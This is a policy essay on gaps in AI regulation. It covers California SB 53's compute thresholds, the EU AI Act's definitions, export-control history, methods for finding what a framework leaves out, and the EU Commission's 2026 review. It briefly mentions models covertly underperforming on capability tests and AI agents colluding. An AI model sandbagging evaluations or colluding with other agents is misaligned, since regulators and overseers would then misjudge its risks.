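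Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the computation. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

Whether a distilled model is covered depends on which computation the law counts. California adds the computation for a model's original training run to the computation for later changes, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A compressed copy of a covered model therefore probably stays covered, but a new model trained on a covered model's answers probably doesn't, because its count starts from zero. New York's original law expressly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed that provision when the state adopted California's wording.

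California's law has another gap, for modified open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it has a frontier model under the law's definition. But that person is not a "frontier developer", because the term covers only developers who have used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves. This spares thousands of small users from a law meant for large companies, but it also leaves nobody with duties for what the modified version can do.

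#### Computation spent on answers

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The same model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much computation its user allows, and no threshold discussed here counts that computation.

Reinforcement learning has also made older measures of training less reliable guides to capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. California's definition counts that stage, so a developer can't escape the law by moving work into it. But an operation used there may add more capability than one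 used in pretraining, and the threshold counts both equally.

### California's review of its definitions

California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (reproduced in ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The review clause sends the Department of Technology in a different direction. The clause gives each of the three definitions an aim:

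- "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of those models who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

None of the three aims covers a model that is dangerous but behind the frontier. If the frontier has moved, the department could follow the clause by recommending a higher threshold, even though that would exempt the kind of model the legislature said it was worried about. It could avoid this by reading the clause in light of the law's purposes, which the clause also mentions.

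The third definition is meant to cover developers with ample resources, but it measures revenue. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and few customers can afford a frontier training run and still fall under the $500 million line. The figure was also negotiated. Amendments to the bill raised it from $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

The California Department of Technology lists five factors that the law obliges it to weigh:

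1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, California's must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them.
4. How simple it is to work out who is covered.
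5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three all favor computation over capability tests. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance and plan to stay above or below the threshold. It can't know in advance what the finished model will be able to do, and outsiders may need weeks of testing to find out. These are good reasons to keep a compute threshold somewhere in the law, but they aren't evidence that the threshold still picks out the right models. A department short of time could easily mistake them for such evidence.

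The first factor could decide the matter. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. If Congress passed it in that form, California would have a statutory reason to keep its threshold even if the technical evidence supported changing it.

The department accepted public input only through an online form and only before 1 June 2026. The report is due by 1 January 2027, so public input has an evidence lag (the time between the last data a review considers and the publication of its findings) of up to seven months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, during that gap. The law requires the department to assess "recent evidence", so its staff can look at later developments themselves, but outside experts had no formal way to submit evidence about them.

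The state's register of agency reports, under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows that the department had not filed the report by August 2026. The deadline was still more than four months away. The register gives no end date for the yearly reporting requirement.

### The EU's relative definition

The EU law uses its computing-power threshold as a shortcut to a broader test. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves, without an amendment. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative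 or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

This handles both failures better than a computing-power threshold alone, because providers of ordinary models above the threshold can be exempted and efficiently trained models below it may still be covered.

The weakness of a relative definition is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when more capable ones appear. Suppose a model can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Two years later it will be just as useful to the amateur, but its provider could correctly argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. This case is realistic, since GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox while trailing the best closed models. A relative definition suits a law about unknown risks, which are likely to appear first in the most capable models, but for a known risk legislators need a fixed level of capability.

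Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives two examples of developments that might make a change necessary, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The article doesn't specify which reason should prevail.

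The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold but, unlike California's department, which can't change the number itself, it has no deadline. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. As of 27 July 2026, the official text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

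### Export limits on computers

The US government has been through this before. From 1991 until 2006 it used a single performance figure to decide which computers needed an export license. The figure was a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and the limit depended on the destination. For military buyers in "Tier 3" countries, a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, it rose as follows:

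| Change announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit did not change for almost four years, while ordinary business computers caught up with it. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the levels every six months. These frequent reviews kept the levels current, with three more increases within 18 months.

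In a 1998 report, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the 1995 decision had relied on a Stanford University study that lacked the evidence to support a central conclusion, that the spread of such computers could not be controlled. The study also had not analyzed how countries of concern might use the machines for military purposes.

GAO's December 2000 report went further and called the whole system ineffective. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed a controlled one, so limits on individual machines no longer restricted how much computing power they could obtain. GAO also said MTOPS was outdated and recommended that the government convene experts to look for alternatives. The government raised the MTOPS limit the next month and again a year later. In 2002 GAO reported that the latest increase also needed more thorough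 analysis to justify it.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", after an agreement among the countries that coordinate such controls. The new measure counts only the high-precision arithmetic that matters most in scientific computing, and gives more weight to the specialized processors of traditional supercomputers than to mass-market chips. This made it easier to distinguish a supercomputer from a collection of commodity parts. Officials have had to keep raising the new limit, as they did the old one.

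More than five years passed between GAO's finding and the change of metric. Officials had kept updating the number on schedule, and only an outside auditor questioned whether it still measured anything useful. Clusters undermined MTOPS limits by letting people combine permitted parts into something the rule was meant to catch. Distillation and longer answering times are undermining training-compute thresholds in roughly the same way. The comparison is imperfect because computer makers who wanted to export pushed steadily for higher limits, whereas some critics of AI thresholds want them raised and others want them lowered.

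### Where a review could move the line

If a review considers only the threshold's number, any change that reduces one failure worsens the other. The review has more options if it can also recommend measuring something other than computing power.

| Change | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the number | Too many covered models, for about a year per tenfold increase | More capable models would escape |
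| Lower the number | Some efficiently trained models would be covered | Many more ordinary models would be covered too |
| Use a share of the largest training run | The number of covered models would stay small | Dangerous models behind the frontier |
| Use the developer's spending | Efficient or distilled models from large companies | Small developers; copies already downloaded |
| Use capability tests | Any dangerous model that somebody tests well | Developers couldn't know their duties before training |

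In Epoch's median projection, a relative compute threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover only about 11 models released in 2030. To apply it, the regulator would need to know the size of that run, which developers often keep secret.

Another analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier rules should apply mainly to companies, and suggests yearly spending on AI research or computation as one possible test. A spending test would satisfy most of California's criteria. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, and an auditor can check it. Spending would also match the aim of covering "well-resourced" developers more closely than revenue does.

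Capability tests are the most relevant measure but the least convenient, and they can understate a model's abilities if elicitation is weak or the model covertly underperforms. The most workable correction is probably to keep computation or spending as a first filter, so that most developers know whether the rules cover them, and to let officials add a model below the threshold when tests show that it has a dangerous ability. The EU already has a version of this in the Commission's power to designate models. California would need new legislation and a way to find such models, because SB 53 does not require reports from a developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations.

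## How can a review find what a framework leaves out?

California's records are unlikely to help a reviewer find a dangerous model below the compute threshold, and most omissions are similarly hard to find. When a rule is faulty, the people it covers complain about it, break it or challenge it in court, and reviewers can study what they did. A missing rule leaves no violations to study, and usually no official is responsible for counting the harm it might have prevented.

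What people report also depends on a framework's categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes California's definition of a critical safety incident, under which the theft of a frontier model's parameters counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The developer often can't know whether that has happened, because the harm occurs outside its systems, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. It could discover a theft, correctly decide that it had nothing to report, and leave the state unaware of it.

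A review can also miss problems when reports are sorted into broad categories. The codes used to report medical device faults to the US Food and Drug Administration have 27 top-level categories, and AI shares one with all other software, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. An official who counted reports at that level couldn't tell a crashed program from a diagnostic model that had become less accurate for some patients.

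Officials sometimes know about a harm but can't add it to the framework. Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within an area already listed and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. Legislators drew up the list from the top down, using what *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract assessment of risk. A use that mainly damaged competition between companies would probably not qualify, however great the damage.

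Company filings under US securities law give a rough measure of how much a disclosure criterion can leave out. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks, including risks from AI, that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. Language models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with a human coder on samples. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after the event. In half of those cases, it did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before or after.

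Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but behind 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the public's sources of information.

### What can be missing

A framework can name a harm and still leave out whoever causes it, so reviewers should look for missing actors, stages, affected groups and means of enforcement as well as missing harms.

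Most US federal AI documents leave out the harm that arises when AI agents interact, for example by colluding or by passing failures from one to another. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found it covered in only 9 of 684 documents.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), companies that deploy those models have to report such incidents only if they use the models in a high-risk system. This leaves a gap, because a deployer may be the first to see something go wrong.

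Frameworks most often miss the stage when a developer uses a system internally before release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined four frameworks from 2025. One of them, a proposed federal law called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only after a developer releases a system to outsiders. It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out legal arguments on both sides. Kwon and Casper trace the gap to product law, in which the danger begins when a finished product is sold. But AI developers use their models for valuable work long before selling them, often with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems.

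Independent news outlets in Turkey are an example of a group that a framework left out. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut their traffic by 60 to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching type of risk in the filings of Google's parent company before or after, because securities disclosure serves investors, not outsiders like these outlets. The people in most danger often have little say in the rules. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* quotes a participant in an expert survey, whose takeaway was that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks were also "the ones least responsible for them".

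Finally, a framework may cover the right harm and the right company but give nobody the means to act. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Governments had set up bodies to evaluate AI models, but almost none of those bodies had the power to act on what they found.

### Searching incidents, risk lists and other countries' rules

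Reviewers can start with harm that has already happened and match it to the framework's provisions:

1. Collect incidents from public databases and the press as well as from the framework's own reports.
2. For each incident, write down who suffered the harm, who could have prevented it, and when.
3. Look for a provision that gave that person or company a relevant duty at that time.
4. Group the incidents that have no such provision. Each group is a possible gap.

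The European Commission, too, drew on an analysis of incidents for its first annual review of the AI Act.

The choice of incidents affects which gaps a review can find. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, matched incidents to nine provisions of the AI Act, the NIST framework and EU data protection law. They began with 1,365 records and kept 480, dropping scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and deliberate misuse. That suited their aim of seeing whether known duties leave visible traces when systems fail. Reviewers looking for gaps should keep the cases that fit existing provisions badly, because those are the most likely to have no provision covering them.

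The same study shows why reviewers should ask whether a duty existed, which they can establish by reading the law, and leave aside whether the company met it. Mumtaz and colleagues searched public reports for keywords suggesting compliance and found no evidence of the AI Act's required monitoring in 77% of incidents. But the monitoring duty did not yet apply when they published, and outsiders had detected 95% of the incidents, so the reports contained little about what companies did internally. For data protection law, the researchers couldn't classify 92% of the relevant cases.

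Incident matching can't find harms that nobody has reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered. About two thirds of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues used came from a monitor that groups news articles. Any such collection will have few reports of slow harms or of harms to people journalists seldom write about.

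#### Comparing the framework with a wide list of risks

A review can find gaps before anything has gone wrong by checking the framework against a list of risks. The most widely used list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) presents as a shared account of what needs governing. It groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. For each type, reviewers look for provisions that address it and rate how fully the provisions cover it.

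Researchers have done this for large collections of documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot covering over 950 of them, in which a language model gave each document a score of 1 to 3 for each risk. A score of 2 means a brief mention, and a 3 requires specific measures, typically in at least a paragraph. Hung and colleagues used these scores for their 684 federal documents, which date from January 2020 to January 2026. A selection of their counts shows how uneven the coverage is:

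| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Failure of governance to keep up | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
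| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

They also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts. The experts rated finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 types of risk, including fraud, but only 20% of the documents that mention AI fraud also mention the financial sector.

The low counts are probably more reliable than the high ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tended to find coverage that wasn't there when a document used a lot of governance language, which inflates the counts. But a count of documents doesn't measure protection. The 684 documents include bills that never passed, and one binding statute may do more than 300 proposals. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, accounts for this by reserving its top score of 3 for provisions with enforcement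 mechanisms. It scores 21 instruments on 29 risks, with an average of 0.64. The scores are one person's judgment, though the post also found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed.

The number of gaps also depends on how finely the list divides the risks. With 24 types, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had missed 50% of incidents. The figure fell to 42% when the researchers merged the types into seven broad domains, and to 26% when they accepted any mention of any AI harm. Reviewers can report fewer gaps by using a shorter list, so they should choose the list before they start.

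Reviewers can use a list of risks compiled from earlier frameworks to find those their own legislators left out. The list will still be missing any risk that all of the earlier frameworks overlooked.

#### Comparing jurisdictions

Reviewers can also look for duties that exist in other jurisdictions. Schwab and colleagues did this by taking one function at a time, such as incident reporting, and recording which jurisdictions had no rule on it. This method reveals missing actors and powers more readily than a list of risks does, and it provides wording that another legislature has already tried.

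Comparing only the best-known laws can mislead. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares each country's whole set of official instruments, because a duty missing from a famous statute may appear in procurement rules or a regulator's guidance. It also records which sources were searched and on what date, so a later reader can tell whether a rule is missing because it doesn't exist or because nobody looked for it.

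Comparing jurisdictions doesn't reveal a gap that they all share. Schwab and colleagues report an earlier comparison of California and the EU, which found that neither requires companies to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. A reviewer comparing the two would see agreement and could miss both gaps. Agreement between American states is even weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because New York and Illinois took their central definitions from California.

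### Asking people to look

Databases, lists and foreign statutes all record problems that somebody has already noticed. Reviewers also need people to think of new ones, preferably people who had no part in writing the framework.

Reviewers can name an outcome that the framework is supposed to prevent, then ask a small team of outsiders to design a way for a company to cause it while obeying every provision. The team might include a lawyer, an engineer and somebody who has worked at a developer. At each step, it must cite the provision it satisfies or avoids so that the reviewers can check the route. *Designing escalation criteria* reports stress tests of California's law and the EU AI Act in a similar spirit. Besides theft, the tests exposed the case of a model that helps a user make a weapon. The developer may see the conversation but not what the user does next, and under most of the reporting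 rules it has nothing to report until somebody is hurt.

This is a good way to find loopholes, missing stages and missing powers, but it is poor at finding harms that nobody intends. The team will also look only for routes to the outcomes it has been given. Publishing a route can help people who want to use it, so reviewers may need to withhold some details until legislators have acted.

#### Scenarios

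Reviewers can look for harms that have not yet occurred by assuming that a likely development has happened and working through the consequences. For example, they might imagine that it is mid-2027, anyone can download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, and someone fine-tunes it and uses it to attack a hospital. They would then ask who would know which model the attacker used, who had a duty to prevent the attack, and who could stop the next one. The person who fine-tuned the model has no duties as a frontier developer under California's law, and the original developer may never hear of the attack.

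The nuclear and transport industries have long used structured versions of this exercise, and health care was slower to adopt them. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two such methods at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs, and its results show that a single exercise can miss many risks. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, worked from the same map of the service's work. The first group asked "what if?" at each step. The second listed how each step could fail and rated the likelihood and severity. The groups found 61 and 72 risks, and each found fewer than half of the other's. The first group fully identified none of the 12 risks that the second group rated most serious.

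Both groups also largely missed the danger that earlier investigations had identified as the most serious, which arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services. The map showed only the steps the clinic controlled. An AI review whose map starts at a model's release would miss internal use for the same reason, however careful its participants were.

#### Open nominations

Reviewers can also invite anyone to name a harm, an actor or a group that the framework overlooks. The invitation should use plain language and shouldn't ask people to choose a statutory category, since the answers that fit no category are the most useful. Reviewers then combine similar answers, check them against the framework's text and publish a response to each set.

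Reviewers should record nominated issues that seem out of scope and regularly check whether the scope should change, as Potts and colleagues recommend. In one of the workshops, participants raised patients' not understanding their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group set it aside because it didn't fit the exercise, so it was left out of the results.

An open invitation favors people with time, organization and something to gain, and the number of nominations reflects how well a group has mobilized more than how badly it has suffered. Reviewers will have to approach some affected groups themselves, because someone rejected for a job by an automated system, for example, may not know that AI was involved.

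### Estimating how many gaps remain

No search finds everything, but two independent searches make it possible to estimate how much is left. Suppose two teams examine the same framework without consulting each other. One finds 12 gaps, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's gaps. If it is equally good at finding every kind of gap, it has found about half of all the gaps there are, and since it found 10, there are about 20. In general,

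N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the teams found and m is the number they have in common. Here that gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different gaps, so about 4 remain.

Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use in software inspections to 1992. Each inspector's search is treated as a catch, and the errors found are treated as the animals. For small numbers, statisticians often prefer a corrected formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives about 19 in the example. Potts and colleagues applied it to their workshops and estimated a total of 190 risks, about 80 more than the 110 or so the two groups had found together.

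#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that a gap on one team's list is no more or less likely than any other gap to be on the other team's list. That assumption fails when the teams have the same training and sources. For example, a framework might have 40 gaps, 20 of which concern the use of AI inside companies, which neither team thinks to examine. If the teams search only for the other 20 and get the results above, the formula still gives 20, because it can estimate only the number of gaps that the teams were capable of finding.

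The problem is usually milder. Some gaps are so obvious that both teams find them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Reviewers can't detect this from the two lists alone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that the assumption of independence can't be directly tested. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to judge whether the first two depend on each other.

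Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the method on real inspections of software requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The version that performed best allows for some errors being harder to find than others.

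Mistakes in deciding which gaps are the same can also make the estimate too high or too low. When two of the hospital researchers independently compared the workshops' lists, they agreed only moderately on which risks matched. In the example, 4 matches instead of 6 would raise the estimate to 30, and 8 would lower it to 15. Somebody outside both teams should do the matching, using rules written in advance.

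Reviewers can make the teams more independent by choosing people with different backgrounds for each and giving the teams different starting points, such as incidents for one and a list of risks for the other. But if the teams differ so much that each finds only its own kind of gap, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

A review could partly check how well its teams find omissions by deleting a few provisions from the copy each team receives and counting how many the team notices are missing. Software testers have used a similar method. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces an early version to a researcher named Mills, in which known errors were added to a program to see how many of them testers caught. The test would probably overstate how well the teams find omissions, since planted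 errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones.

With two or three teams, reviewers should usually publish the estimate as a rough minimum. It is most useful for deciding whether to keep searching. If the lists barely overlap, most gaps have yet to be found. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the search is nearly complete, because the teams may think alike. The estimate also doesn't show how much the undiscovered gaps matter, since it counts trivial and serious gaps equally.

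### When a gap should stay open

An obvious objection is that people whose job is to find gaps will always find some, and that every gap they find will turn into another rule. The risk is real if a review treats its list of gaps as a list of recommendations. But an absence from one framework can have a good explanation, and Hung and colleagues caution that thin coverage in AI documents doesn't prove that a risk lacks adequate rules. Finance and health care already have extensive general regulation, which their data exclude. Reviewers can meet the objection by recording a status for every gap:

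| Status | What the review should record |
|---|---|
| Deliberate | Who decided, for what reason, and what would change the decision |
| Covered by other law | The provision, who enforces it, and a case in which it has worked |
| Unintended | The likely harm, and whether a rule would cost more than it prevented |
| Unclear | What evidence would settle the matter |

The American frontier laws, for example, leave out discrimination. They concern deaths on a large scale and damage of a billion dollars or more. The Center for Data Innovation argues that they should continue to leave it out, because frontier laws apply to how companies build a system, while civil rights and privacy rules, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions, apply to how people use it. A reviewer in California could accept that argument, record the gap as deliberate and covered by other law, and recommend no change.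 Kwon and Casper take a similar approach to internal use, setting out the trade-offs of several remedies and asking governments to choose "deliberately rather than incidentally".

Some unintended gaps can be closed without adding a new duty. California requires reports on internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define a key word, "extensively". Defining it would close part of the gap and might also spare companies from reporting out of caution.

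Claims that another law covers a harm deserve the most skepticism, because they are easy to make and they end the inquiry. Supporters of investor-focused disclosure, for example, argue that harms to outsiders eventually lead to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue for the company, and so appear in its filings anyway. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,049 incidents in which the company had not disclosed the type of risk beforehand. The company disclosed the risk in its next regular filing, or reported the incident itself, in only 99 of them. Lawsuits can take years, so some of the rest may appear later. Until they do, a reviewer has little basis for recording harms of this kind as covered by securities law.

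## What did the first annual review of the EU AI Act find?

The European Commission found one potential gap in the AI Act's list of bans and proposed no change to the bans or the high-risk uses. The gap concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. By the time the review came out on 20 May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states had already agreed to ban such systems.

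The findings are in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), COM(2026) 234. The review was due in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026), so it was about nine months late.

### The tests for adding a ban or a high-risk use

The AI Act has no criteria for adding to the bans in Article 5, so the Commission inferred some from the purpose of the existing ones. It would consider an amendment only if two conditions held together:

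1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and Article 5 does not cover it.
2. A gap remains even after other EU law has been taken into account.

The practice must also be "particularly harmful and abusive", a phrase from the Act's explanation of the existing bans.

The second condition leaves a lot to judgment because the Commission did not specify how good the protection under other laws must be before a ban becomes unnecessary. Almost any serious harm already breaks some EU law, but the Commission accepts that other laws may address an AI practice from a different angle or lack suitable enforcement.

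For high-risk uses, the Commission applied the Article 7 test. To be added, a new use must fall within one of Annex III's eight areas and be at least as risky to people as the uses already listed. The factors include how widely people are likely to use the system, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. Novelty and public concern are not enough. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection.

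The test's result depends on what the Commission compares a use with. Several incidents involved cameras that detect traffic offenses or track crowd density. The Commission compared these cameras with the other police uses on the list and decided that they posed less risk, mainly because a traffic offense has milder consequences than a criminal one.

### What governments and the public told the Commission

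At four meetings of AI Board subgroups in May and June 2025, the AI Office asked member states whether the bans or the high-risk list needed to change. Most of the governments present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Seven wrote that the high-risk list needed no change either. The governments had little experience with the rules, since the bans had applied only since February 2025 and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

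The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. It was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules but included several questions about the two lists. Companies sent 150 of the responses, individuals 138, business or other associations 93, and civil society organizations 56.

Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed additions to Annex III. The Commission reports that a "significant number" considered the current bans sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. The responses therefore can't show how many people approved of the bans. They are more useful as a source of suggestions, which the Commission assessed individually or in groups.

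### How the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents

The third source was the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database that uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from the news. The Commission took all 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, a period that began just after negotiators settled the content of the AI Act. It sorted the incidents into six groups and examined two of those groups in detail.

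| Group | Approximate share | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Set them aside |
| Probably covered by the rules on AI in regulated products | 10% | Set them aside |
| Probably covered by transparency duties | Not given | Set them aside |
| Hypothetical risks that had caused no harm | Not given | Set them aside |
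| Relevant to the bans | 20% | Examined them |
| Relevant to the high-risk areas | 10% | Examined them |

The last two shares come from the Commission's statement that it examined around 30% of the incidents and that about two thirds of those concerned the bans. That is roughly 760 incidents for the bans and 380 for the high-risk list.

The largest group of incidents included privacy violations, copyright disputes and military uses of AI. Leaving out military uses makes sense because the Act does not apply to them. The case for leaving out privacy violations is less clear, because they could be a sign that EU data protection law, which applied throughout the period, wasn't preventing this kind of harm. The Commission checked only whether a law covered each incident and did not assess whether that law worked.

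The rules for AI in regulated products had not yet taken effect. Incidents involving such AI mostly concerned medical devices and self-driving vehicles, and the Commission expected the Act to reduce this harm once its rules applied. Two months later, legislators postponed those rules.

The Commission then compared the remaining incidents with the text of the Act. Some clearly fell under an existing ban, such as emotion recognition at work, and some had too little detail to classify. A "considerable number" were not clearly covered. The Commission used phrases like this throughout because the database contains only short summaries, which often lack the detail needed to classify an incident accurately.

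That caution is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to check. A reader can't tell whether the finding on intimate images depends on 20 incidents or 300. The Commission also did not publish its classification of each incident or say whether a second person checked it. Allmendinger and colleagues, who sorted 9,001 incidents to study company disclosures, at least compared a sample of their results with a human coder's.

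### One potential gap and ten topics to monitor

For its finding on intimate images, the Commission examined two existing bans, one on AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior and one on AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability. It concluded that neither covers a system that makes sexual images of somebody, because such a system does not manipulate the victim into doing anything harmful.

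This settles the first of the Commission's two conditions, but the report contains no comparable analysis of the second. It does not explain why the criminal and platform laws that might apply to sexual deepfakes fall short. By contrast, when one member state suggested banning AI systems for developing or distributing malware, the Commission decided that EU cybersecurity and criminal law seemed to cover the risk well enough. Both kinds of conduct can already be crimes. The different results may be justified, but the Commission did not explain them.

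It marked ten other topics for further monitoring:

| Topic | Who raised it | Why the Commission proposed no change |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | One member state | Other EU law seems to cover it |
| Emotion recognition in settings such as migration | Public consultation | It is already high-risk, and no evidence shows that this is too weak |
| Manipulative and addictive design | Public consultation | Existing bans cover the worst cases, and other laws may cover more |
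| Scams and financial fraud | Public consultation; incidents | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Political disinformation | Incidents | Transparency duties and other laws cover part of it |
| Companion and therapy chatbots | One member state; public consultation | Existing rules cover some of them, and more evidence is needed |
| Decisions on driving, firearms and explosives permits | One member state | There is little evidence of high risk |
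| Tenant screening, social housing and more kinds of insurance | Public consultation | Guidelines may clarify the present list |
| Debt collection | Public consultation | The extent of use and harm is unclear |
| Infrastructure systems that are not safety components | Public consultation | The extent of use and harm is unclear |

The Commission did not specify what evidence would lead it to act on any of these topics. Without such a standard, it could keep monitoring a topic year after year, however much evidence accumulated.

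Waiting is easiest to defend for scams, because the existing bans on manipulation may cover most serious AI fraud if national authorities interpret the "significant harm" requirement generously. The bans apply only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and somebody has to show that the system plausibly led to the victim's loss. The authorities had not yet decided how large a loss has to be.

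Annex III's area for justice and democratic processes already includes AI systems intended to influence elections, but the Commission was unsure whether that entry covers political disinformation campaigns that use deepfakes. It left the question to its guidelines on high-risk systems, which could extend protection in practice without changing the list.

The case for waiting is weaker for therapy chatbots. A chatbot sold as a treatment is a medical device, a manipulative one may be banned, and one that recognizes emotions may be high-risk. Most others do not fit any use in Annex III, so the main duty under the Act is to tell users they are talking to a machine. The Commission plans to collect more evidence, especially once the high-risk rules apply. But those rules require incident reports only from providers of high-risk systems, so they will produce little information about other chatbots.

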